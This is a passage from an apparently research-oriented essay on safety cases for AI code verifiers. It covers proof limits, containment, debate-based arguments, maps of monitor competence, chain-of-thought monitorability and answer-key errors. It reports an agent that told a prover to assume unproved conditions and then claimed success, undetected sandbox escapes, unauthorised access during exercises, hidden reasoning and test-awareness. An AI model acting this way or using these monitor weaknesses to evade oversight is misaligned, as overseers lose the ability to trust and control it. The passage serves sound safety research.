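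AI systems often make this kind of mistake when they write the statements themselves. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a tool-using agent translated 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% met the study's criterion for matching the original.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, found much the same in software. They built formal specifications for 500 real programming issues and gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Giving Claude a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but asking it to write its own brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

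Proved software can therefore have serious faults. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software, and the proving tool established all 49,280 conditions it had to check. In one component, for encrypted remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The opening handshake worked, and the fault appeared only when the first encrypted message exchanged with another program failed. Nobody had specified the formula as something to prove. Another time, an agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it instructed the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp also notes that the proofs cover the source code, but the compiler that turns it into machine code is unverified.

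In the running example, engineers might require a proof that every request for customer data still goes through the permission check after a change. They could write the statement to be proved, spend a week examining it, and reuse it for thousands of changes. This seems to me the best use of proof here. If every change needs a new statement, someone has to judge whether each one is right, and if another AI does that, the company again relies on a verifier with unknown limits. For many kinds of harmful change, such as one that quietly copies customer data into a log, perhaps nobody has a suitable statement to prove.

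### Taking no credit for the verifier

An author can also write the case as though the verifier passed everything. If there are at most 10 harmful changes a quarter and the tolerated average is 0.1, the other safeguards must stop 99% of the harm by themselves. The company can still use the verifier, which will probably prevent some incidents, but no claim in the case depends on it. This works only if the company hasn't weakened any of the other safeguards because it had the verifier.

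*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to the software through which an agent acts. It models the AI as a procedure that might return any action, and proves that the surrounding software enforces its policy regardless of which one it returns. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training, abilities or intentions. The paper carries out the proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

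The guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through the verified interface, which a flaw in the operating system could allow the agent to bypass. The policy must also concern things the software can recognise, such as an action's type and target. The company could use this method to ensure that the agent never touches release scripts, but not to tell whether a permitted edit to application code contains a subtle security hole, which is the judgement it wanted an AI verifier to make.

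### Checking every pass again

The verifier's limits also stop mattering if a checker of known competence examines every passed change before it takes effect. Reviewers who examine only the blocked changes will correct false alarms, but they will never see a harmful change that the verifier passed.

The company can't do this by hand, with about 9,700 passes a quarter and time for only 500 reviews. It would have to cut the agent's output to around 500 changes, and the safety case would then rest on human reviewers, whose miss rate is also unmeasured. Rechecking is more practical where answers are hard to find but easy to test. Bloomfield and Rushby mention plans, schedules and other designs that conventional tools can analyse. If a proposed schedule satisfies every constraint, it doesn't matter how an AI came up with it. They warn that this approach fails when a design is too original for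 the tools to analyse, and that some problems, such as choosing a strategy, have no reliable tool.

### Capping the harm from one miss

If a single miss can do only limited damage, the safety case can tolerate errors even if nobody knows where the verifier will err. In the simplest version, each miss does at most c of harm and the agent submits at most N harmful changes, so the total harm can't exceed N × c even if the verifier misses all of them. The company might release each change to 1% of its customers for a week and withdraw it automatically if anything goes wrong. That would limit the harm from a fault that appears within the week, but not from a back door that stays unused for a year.

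*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops a more ambitious version for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The risk is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Its developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a model that simulates human judgement picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy in the debate. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the datacentre is reset.

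The sketch has four main claims:

- The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps that share below a limit, ε.
- An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues admit they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails, so they assume every remaining error does as much damage as possible. They then argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, more than the agent could manage at its error rate.

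Suppose, for illustration, that a run consists of 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If the error rate holds within every run, the agent gets at most one bad action per run, well short of the ten it needs, and the argument holds. If the rate holds only on average, the agent could behave perfectly for nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, sabotaging one run in ten. If errors were independent, the chance of sabotage would be about one in nine million per run. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the agent being unable to concentrate its errors in one run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, though Buhl and colleagues accept that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate because the same system is behind them.

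The sketch doesn't require knowing which cases contain errors, but it still requires a limit on how many errors there are. Support for that limit is currently weak because it depends on evidence that the agent did not deliberately avoid certain winning strategies during training, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques and that it breaks down in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could cause great harm.

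### Must engineers understand what they rely on?

Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer that critical systems not depend on measured AI behaviour. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers must understand almost completely how a critical system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They think this is infeasible for AI components, so they want to trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that engineers can understand.

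Their main reason is that testing can't demonstrate the low failure rates that critical systems need. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running continuously. Aviation establishes such low rates by relying on prior confidence from understanding the design.

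The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that AI components deserve some credit for how well they have performed in tests. The best argument for it is that there is often no alternative. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area whatever the AI flying it does, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which generally takes machine learning. Automatic emergency braking can work without it, but is crude and covers only some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this argument and conclude that practice needs both perspectives. They also allow that statistical testing might provide adequate assurance where the stakes are lower.

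The code verifier is more like the car than the drone, because whether a change is harmful usually depends on what the code means. Some reliance on measured behaviour is therefore hard to avoid, and the RobotCorp case relies on it by basing its argument on a detection rate. For a target of 1%, I think this is reasonable inside the tested region, since it takes hundreds of test cases rather than a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection still applies fully outside that region, where there is neither measurement nor understanding.

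They suggest limiting the conditions in which such systems operate and having them disengage elsewhere. The company could do this by letting the agent change only application code, which would reduce u to the share of harmful application changes that differ from anything in the tests. Engineers would then have to identify those changes.

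## Mapping where the verifier works and where it fails

Engineers need a map of the verifier's competence to identify changes that are unlike anything in the tests. They record a few features of each case, such as the length of a code change, and use them to divide the cases into regions. They then note the evidence on the verifier's miss rate in each region. The map should also include untested regions, marked as unknown.

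### Declaring limits before relying on a system

Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, these conditions can include weather, location, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city with speed limits up to 40 miles an hour, except in snow. A driverless vehicle that is about to leave its domain has to reach a safe stop or some other low-risk state by itself. The domain records only what the designers intended. A car could still drive badly in heavy rain when its domain includes heavy rain, so the maker also needs test evidence from inside the domain.

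ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also have to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This search matters for the company in the running example too, because it can keep its agent away from release scripts but not from a weakness nobody has thought of.

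Chemists have gone furthest in making such limits computable. Regulators sometimes accept a computer model's prediction of a chemical's toxicity in place of an animal test. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating these models, one of which requires "a defined domain of applicability". Under EU chemicals law, a company can rely on a model's prediction for a substance only if the substance falls inside the model's domain.

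To compute the domain, chemists describe each molecule by a few numbers, or descriptors, such as its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. The simplest domain is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each descriptor among the model's training chemicals. Parts of that box may contain no training chemicals at all, so many chemists use leverage instead. Leverage measures how far a molecule lies from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely the data are spread. For one descriptor x and n training chemicals with average x̄, it is

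h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

For several descriptors, the formula becomes h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training data with a column of ones added, and x is the new molecule's row in the same format. A common rule treats a prediction as unreliable if h is above 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors. That limit is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals.

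Suppose a model uses only molecular weight, and its 100 training chemicals have an average weight of 300 with a standard deviation of 50. The leverage limit is then 3 × 2/100 = 0.06. A molecule of weight 400 has a leverage of 0.01 + 10,000/250,000 = 0.05 and falls inside the domain, while one of weight 450 has a leverage of 0.10 and falls outside. A molecule in a gap in the middle of the data can still have low leverage, so some chemists measure the distance from a new molecule to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

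Engineers could calculate similar distances for code changes from the number of lines and files changed, and could use them in deployment to flag unfamiliar changes. But the usefulness of these distances depends on the descriptors. Two molecules with almost identical descriptors can differ greatly in toxicity. Similarly, if engineers record only the length of a change, they can't distinguish a two-line change that removes a permission check from one that corrects a spelling mistake. A scheming agent, unlike a molecule, can also choose where in the domain its changes fall.

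### Choosing the dimensions

A dimension is worth recording if the verifier's miss rate varies along it. Ideally, engineers can also tell where a case falls along it without knowing whether the case is harmful, as chemists can compute a molecule's descriptors without knowing whether it is toxic. Five dimensions are sensible candidates for most verifiers.

| Dimension | In the running example | Can engineers record it for every change? |
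|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Security hole or disabled safeguard | No |
| Length and complexity | Lines and files changed | Yes |
| Subject matter | Login code, payment code, release scripts | Yes |
| What the verifier can see | The changed lines, the whole codebase, the agent's reasoning | Yes |
| Relative ability | The agent's model compared with the verifier's | Only roughly |

Kind of harm is probably the most obvious dimension, but it is hard to use because nobody knows what harm a live change contains until someone finds it. Engineers can measure a miss rate for each kind of harm in test cases, where they planted the harm themselves, but they can't sort live changes the same way. The company can send long changes to a person if the verifier is weak on them, but it can't do this for changes that disable safeguards. If the verifier is weak on those, the safety case has to allow for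 the higher miss rate or show that such changes are rare.

Recording everything isn't practical either. Five dimensions with three levels each would give 3⁵ = 243 regions. Showing that the miss rate is at most 1% takes about 300 planted changes, even if the verifier catches them all, so testing every region separately would take about 73,000. The company has to choose a few dimensions and accept that they may be the wrong ones.

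### When the map has the wrong dimensions

Reading the verifier's errors usually reveals a bad choice of dimensions for the map. Suppose engineers plant 400 harmful changes, half of them security holes and half disabled safeguards, and the verifier misses 10 of each kind. If the map divides changes only by kind of harm, the miss rate is 5% everywhere. One engineer then reads the 20 missed changes and notices that 16 are more than 500 lines long.

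| Length of change | Planted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 lines | 320 | 4 | 1.25% |
| Over 500 lines | 80 | 16 | 20% |

If length made no difference, about four of the 20 misses would be long changes, and the chance of 16 or more being long would be below one in ten million.

The company might also notice that the verifier's miss rate in use differs from its rate in tests, although the mix of cases looks the same on the map. If half of the agent's harmful changes were long, the verifier would miss 10.6% of all harmful changes, about twice the test rate, even if the two kinds of harm were still equally common.

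Engineers who look at enough features will eventually find a cluster by luck, since on average one in 20 irrelevant features will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. They should therefore plant new changes to check a suspected pattern, and design them to separate possible causes. For instance, long changes tend to touch many files, so testing long changes to a single file would help show whether length itself is the problem.

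An unrecorded dimension can also distort the test itself. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when an AI assistant had given one customer another customer's data. In the first version of the test, the wrong value was larger, later or of a higher grade than the right one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way. A monitor could therefore beat chance just by flagging large values. Two frontier models had reviewed and approved all 40 scenarios, but a simple statistical test showed that a split this lopsided would arise by chance only about three times in 100,000. Three of Xu's findings did not hold after the test was repaired. In one, models given the correct value for comparison reached 90% on the original test but 68.2% on the repaired one.

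### How much the kind of harm matters

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. Half of the cases contained misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart. The misbehaviour was of three kinds:

- Safety and permission violations, such as complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias, where a model that can answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer because of a hint in the prompt.
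- Specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how a task is set or scored, so that its work looks successful but doesn't do what people wanted.

The models' overall miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Safety violations were the easiest to catch. Monitors often missed sycophancy but seldom raised false alarms about it, while results on specification gaming varied widely between models. Monitors instructed to quote evidence for their verdicts missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more harmless cases. A company that rewords its verifier's instructions may therefore need to reassess where the verifier works and where it fails.

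Yang and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by training it on examples of misbehaviour. After training on safety violations in code, its miss rate on such violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. A test set split equally between the two kinds would give an overall miss rate of 43%, which is far from the rate on either. After training on all the data, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Training on sycophancy cut misses almost everywhere, but the model then flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases.

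These rates may not apply to the best current monitors. The trained model was small, although a version twice the size showed the same pattern, and the benchmark mostly covered cheap models. On the other hand, the specification-gaming cases may have been easier than real ones, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that two experts agreed on. Their training result suggests that if a company trains its verifier on past incidents, the verifier may get much better at catching those incidents but worse at catching other problems. A test made up of similar incidents would show only the improvement.

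### What the verifier can see and what it looks for

A verifier may miss a harmful case because it lacks the necessary information, the ability to use it, or an indication of what to look for. Xu's repaired test helps separate these causes. In the test, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant either gives the right one or leaks another customer's. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. Its score is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean exchanges it approves (balanced accuracy), so guessing scores 50%.

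Xu starts from a limit on how well any monitor could do. Let A be the set of exchanges that a monitor approves, P₀(A) the chance that a clean exchange is in A, and P₁(A) the chance that a leak is. Then

balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance (TV) between clean exchanges and leaks is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all choices of A. So no monitor that reads a single exchange can score above ½ + ½TV, however capable it is. This limit ranges from ½, when clean exchanges and leaks look exactly alike (TV = 0) and no monitor can beat guessing, to 1, when they never look alike (TV = 1) and a perfect score is possible.

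Xu built the test so that TV was known exactly. In one version, a coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to the user, so TV was 0. In another, the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, so TV was 1. Nine language models scored about 50% on the first version, which is the best possible result. On the second they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%, although a 20-line program scored 100%.

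Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the request. The average score for the seven models in this trial rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The sentence gave them no information about the exchange, and it would not have helped if they had been unable to tell a blood group from an address, so about 61% of the shortfall from 100% came from not knowing what to look for. The score stayed at chance on the version where TV was 0, as it should if the new sentence didn't give away the answer. Xu can't say whether the remaining 16 points reflect a lack of ability or some other missing instruction.

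Noticing an odd answer without being told to look for it is itself an ability, and a verifier in use will meet harms nobody thought to name. The safety case therefore has to use the miss rate the verifier achieves with its actual instructions, whatever causes the misses. It is still useful for engineers to know whether a miss comes from the instructions or the model, because rewriting instructions takes much less work than finding a stronger model. How much rewriting them would help a current verifier is uncertain, since the strongest of Xu's nine models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2024 and 2025.

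Better instructions can't help a monitor that is missing the information it needs. Xu tested this on the version where TV was 0 by giving monitors different things to compare the exchange with.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a rerun with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
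| The exchange and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the first row, the rule told monitors to imagine the rerun, but this did not help. Monitors needed both the information and the rule to do well. A code verifier that sees only the changed lines has the same difficulty when a change is harmful only because of how another part of the software uses it. The map should therefore separate verifiers that read only the changed lines from those that read the whole codebase, even if they use the same model.

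Telling a verifier what to look for can also create a new area where it fails. When Xu told monitors to compare only the detail the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors told to compare everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also blocked 75.7% of clean exchanges.

Monitors that did well on one kind of problem did not always do well on another. When Xu gave monitors a rerun and a comparison rule for detecting sycophancy, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on data leaks, fell to chance on sycophancy. Conversation length also affected models unevenly. As conversations grew from 2 to 64 turns, five of seven models held steady or improved, while the other two fell by up to 39 points. The average declined smoothly, although no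 individual model did. A company therefore has to measure the effect of length on its own verifier rather than rely on a published average.

The map should also give the miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, rather than a combined score such as balanced accuracy, which gives 50% to a monitor that blocks everything. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* instead multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases passed, so such a monitor scores zero. But a monitor that misses 10% of bad cases and raises no false alarms still gets the same score as one that misses nothing and flags 10% of harmless cases, and the two are very different for a safety case.

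### The gap in ability between the two systems

The checked system's ability relative to the verifier is the hardest of the five dimensions to measure. An early attempt was Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who set language models against each other in four games. In each, a "guard" tried to keep an adversary in check:

- In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify the killer among them.
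- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for a hidden flaw that the adversary has put into a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and another model narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If the guard's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

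1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its adversary has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model received one rating as guard and another as adversary in each game. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the adversary were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed the guard to work through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, wherever that would help.

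| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate has to be read against a baseline of 50%, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is the game closest to the running example, but its figure isn't the rate at which the guard catches flaws, because the adversary also lost if its flaw didn't work. Stronger models won more often because they produced more working flaws, but each working flaw was no more likely to get past the guard. In the games actually played, even the strongest adversaries did not win much more than half the time against the weakest guards, so the 10% seems to depend heavily on extrapolation. The flaws were also simple enough that people often found them obvious.

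These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The differences between games are more informative. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the adversary much more than the guard. So engineers can't infer a verifier's miss rate from the difference between two general capability scores. They have to test the verifier against the agent on the task it will check.

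A weaker verifier may do better if it only has to make small judgements. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break a requirement into simple questions about what an agent did. Ordinary software extracts some answers, such as dates and prices, and the model supplies the rest. A solver, a conventional program, then checks whether the answers satisfy the requirement. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent stays within budget but books the hotel from 15 March, although the flight arrives on 16 March. A model that judges the whole record at once might miss the mismatch, but the solver will detect it if it has the correct dates.

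With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with more than 90% accuracy. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues took the right answers from a majority vote of three frontier models. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with other AI verifiers, whose errors nobody measured. The figure also combines missed deception with false alarms. The solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the model's answers, so if the model wrongly records that the agent ran a test, the conclusion may be wrong too.

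Xu's later results also suggest that a stronger model isn't always the remedy. Across the nine monitors, general ability had no clear relationship to how far a model fell short of the best possible score, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### When a new model replaces the old one

A map describes how well one verifier checks the work of one system. When the company moves its agent to a newer model, the agent may submit different kinds of change, make subtler mistakes or reveal less about what it is doing. Any of these can alter the miss rate even if the verifier stays the same.

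In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how this happens for verifiers that read an agent's chain of thought. They measured two properties that make such reading less useful: how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without writing, and some changes in model architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. They call the two properties imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way.

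AISI's tests of new models before release suggest the same. Taylor and colleagues report that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

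AISI also tested a monitor that saw only an agent's actions, not its reasoning. In the least protected of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

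AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. With those included, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% also depends on how often the model escapes, so it differs from the monitor's miss rate, which is the share of successful escapes that raised no alarm. Part of the increase from 15% to 45% could come from the newer model being better at escaping. A safety case that used the figure would have to separate the model's ability to escape from the monitor's failure to detect escapes.

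New models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. According to 凤凰网, developers' own reports match the general trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

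A small calculation shows what this could do to the code verifier. Suppose it reads the agent's reasoning as well as its code. It misses 1% of harmful changes when the reasoning reveals the harm and 30% when only the code does. If the current agent's reasoning reveals 98% of its harmful changes, the overall miss rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1.6%.

If a new agent's reasoning reveals only 80% of them, the miss rate becomes

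0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%.

The verifier is no worse at judging either kind of change, yet it now misses more than four times as many. If the map had recorded whether the reasoning revealed the harm, the company could have re-estimated that share for the new agent and anticipated the increase. It would still need to check that the 1% and 30% figures held, because the new agent's code might also be harder to judge. Until then, the safest course would be to keep the old agent or, as RobotCorp plans to do, let the new one propose changes but not merge them.

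## Building test cases whose right answers are known

To fill in the map, engineers run the verifier on harmful changes for which they already know the right verdict. This verdict, the ground truth, has to come from a source other than the verifier being tested. Ordinary traffic rarely provides it, because most changes are harmless and nobody knows which ones are not. Engineers therefore have to find harmful changes in old records or make new ones.

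### Where harmful cases come from

| Source | How engineers know the right answer | Main cost | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Somebody found the damage | Searching the records | Harm nobody noticed, and harm that only newer agents will do |
| Inserted faults | Somebody put the fault there | Confirming that each fault does harm | Faults nobody thought to insert, and subtle ones |
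| Cases written by experts | The expert designed the harm | Skilled time | Most regions, because there are few cases |
| A model told to misbehave | Its instructions, confirmed by the outcome | Computing, and checking that each attack works | Harm the model can't devise or wouldn't choose |

Incidents are the most realistic test cases, but there are few of them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises that were meant to be cut off from the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for more. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

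Four cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they can expose a weakness. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The incidents also revealed a gap in Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had never included an exercise quite like these.

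Inserting faults is the easiest way to fill a chosen region with test cases. For example, an engineer can take 300 harmless changes to release scripts and remove a safeguard in each. But an inserted fault doesn't always do harm. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning programs with inserted bugs, measures how the bugs affect a program's results, and separately records those that have no effect and any that improve the results.

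Experts can write the subtle cases that automatic insertion tends to leave out, such as a code clean-up that drops one permission check. But if each case takes a day to write, 300 would take one engineer more than a year, and they would cover only what that engineer could imagine.

Ordinary models may not supply cases of misbehaviour, so the remaining option is to have a model misbehave on purpose. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models chances to sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no sabotage. A grading model flagged some transcripts, but all the flagged ones that people checked were false alarms. The team found the grader hard to tune without real sabotage to test it on. Anthropic did obtain cases by training a model to misbehave. None of its eight production models carried out the attack in a simplified simulation of the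 Hugging Face incident, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

Engineers can't determine a test case's right answer from the model's instructions alone, because the model may refuse or bungle the attack, as adversaries in the Backdoor Code game sometimes did. They have to run each attack and see whether it succeeds.

### When an AI writes the answer key

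Labelling cases is slow, so a company may want a second model to write the answer key. Someone then has to establish that the second model is right, and using a third model to check it leaves the third model unchecked. The problem is worst when the models are similar, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

Suppose the verifier misses a share m of harmful changes, the model that writes the key misses a share k, and a share s escapes both. The key labels only 1 − k of the harmful changes as harmful. Among those are the m − s that the verifier alone misses. If the key never labels a harmless change as harmful, the measured miss rate is

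(m − s) / (1 − k).

Suppose each model misses 10% of the changes it should catch. If their misses are independent, s, the share both miss, is 1%, and the measured miss rate is correctly 10%. If half of each model's misses are shared, the measured rate drops to about 5.6%. If both models miss exactly the same changes, the measured rate is zero, even though the verifier still misses 10%.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, treats such "circular judgments" as a risk that can arise by accident, for instance when the same underlying model is used on both sides. It guards against this by using models from different families, Claude and Llama. That probably helps, but models from different families can also share blind spots. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave 150 code changes to five models from four companies, and none of the models found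 anything in 19 of the changes.

High agreement between two models can look more convincing than it should. Two verifiers that each blocked 2% of changes at random would agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges and found that 85% agreement on one popular benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Even a high kappa wouldn't solve the problem here, because two models that make the same mistakes agree very well.

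The regress ends where the answer rests on something other than a similar model's opinion. In the running example, that could be:

- An outcome. Engineers run the change in a sandbox and use it to read customer data without permission.
- A proof. A conventional program proves that the change breaks a stated rule.
- Experts with enough time. Two engineers spend a day on one change, with the whole codebase in front of them.
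- Knowledge of the insertion. An engineer removed the permission check, so nobody has to detect that it is missing.

Tests establish the right answer more reliably for harmful changes than for harmless ones. One successful break-in shows that a change is harmful, but a change that passes every test may still be faulty, as Ma and colleagues found with AI-written patches.

### Answer keys can be wrong

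Knowing which fault someone inserted doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, inserted rule violations into the records of AI trading agents and asked AI auditors to find them. In one task, the agent intends to put 56% of its portfolio into a single asset and the risk check approves that amount, which breaks the rule capping any holding at 35%. Changing the recorded intention to 28% breaks another rule, because the approved amount then differs from the intended one and the record contains no explanation.

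In the first version of the benchmark, an edit of this kind created a second violation, but the key listed only one. Auditors that reported the other violation lost marks for a correct finding, and Xue at first thought they preferred a different reading of the same event. Correcting the key removed that penalty, but the auditors had still often failed to report the violation it originally listed. Their instructions may have contributed to these omissions by referring to exactly one altered record or one defect.

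Xue then built 300 new tasks, each containing zero, one or two violations, and used a task only if two separately written sets of rule checks found exactly the violations in the answer key. One auditor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named both violations in 78 of the 100 tasks that had two, but the tasks with no violations showed that it also raised false alarms, reporting problems in 98 of 100. It gave exactly the right answer in only 21 of the two-violation tasks. The new key is complete only for the rules Xue coded, so an auditor that found some other genuine defect would still lose marks.

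Answer keys based on outcomes can also be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware, using simulation to decide which designs were faulty. In six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs, the logic was sound and the failure came from a quirk of the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses. Three of them also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator. All of those misses came from the three unsound cases, and nine of the 12 models missed nothing on the remaining cases.

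Test cases that are meant to be error-free can contain real errors. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, built 74 sets of research results intended to have no errors, and an AI auditor flagged 12. Eight of those 12 had genuine defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Counting those eight as defective lowers the false-alarm rate from 16% (12 of 74) to 6% (4 of 66). This correction still relies on AI to check AI, since models made all the ratings in Dong's studies.

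An answer key extracted automatically from old records may be worse still. Kumar and colleagues scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of a model's findings that are right. Their best model scored 0.847 on inserted bugs but only 0.066 on 50 real bug fixes. The real changes were longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5. But the key also treated everything a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, although fixes often include reformatting and unrelated clean-up. On another set of 50 real changes, where people had picked out the problems, the same model scored 0.364. The two sets of real changes differ in other ways, but the key seems likely to have caused part of the drop.

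*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI code reviewers on changes that each have one recorded bug and may contain others. Because the answer key may be incomplete, its "known-defect detection rate" measures only how often a reviewer finds the recorded bug. The benchmark counts other useful comments separately.

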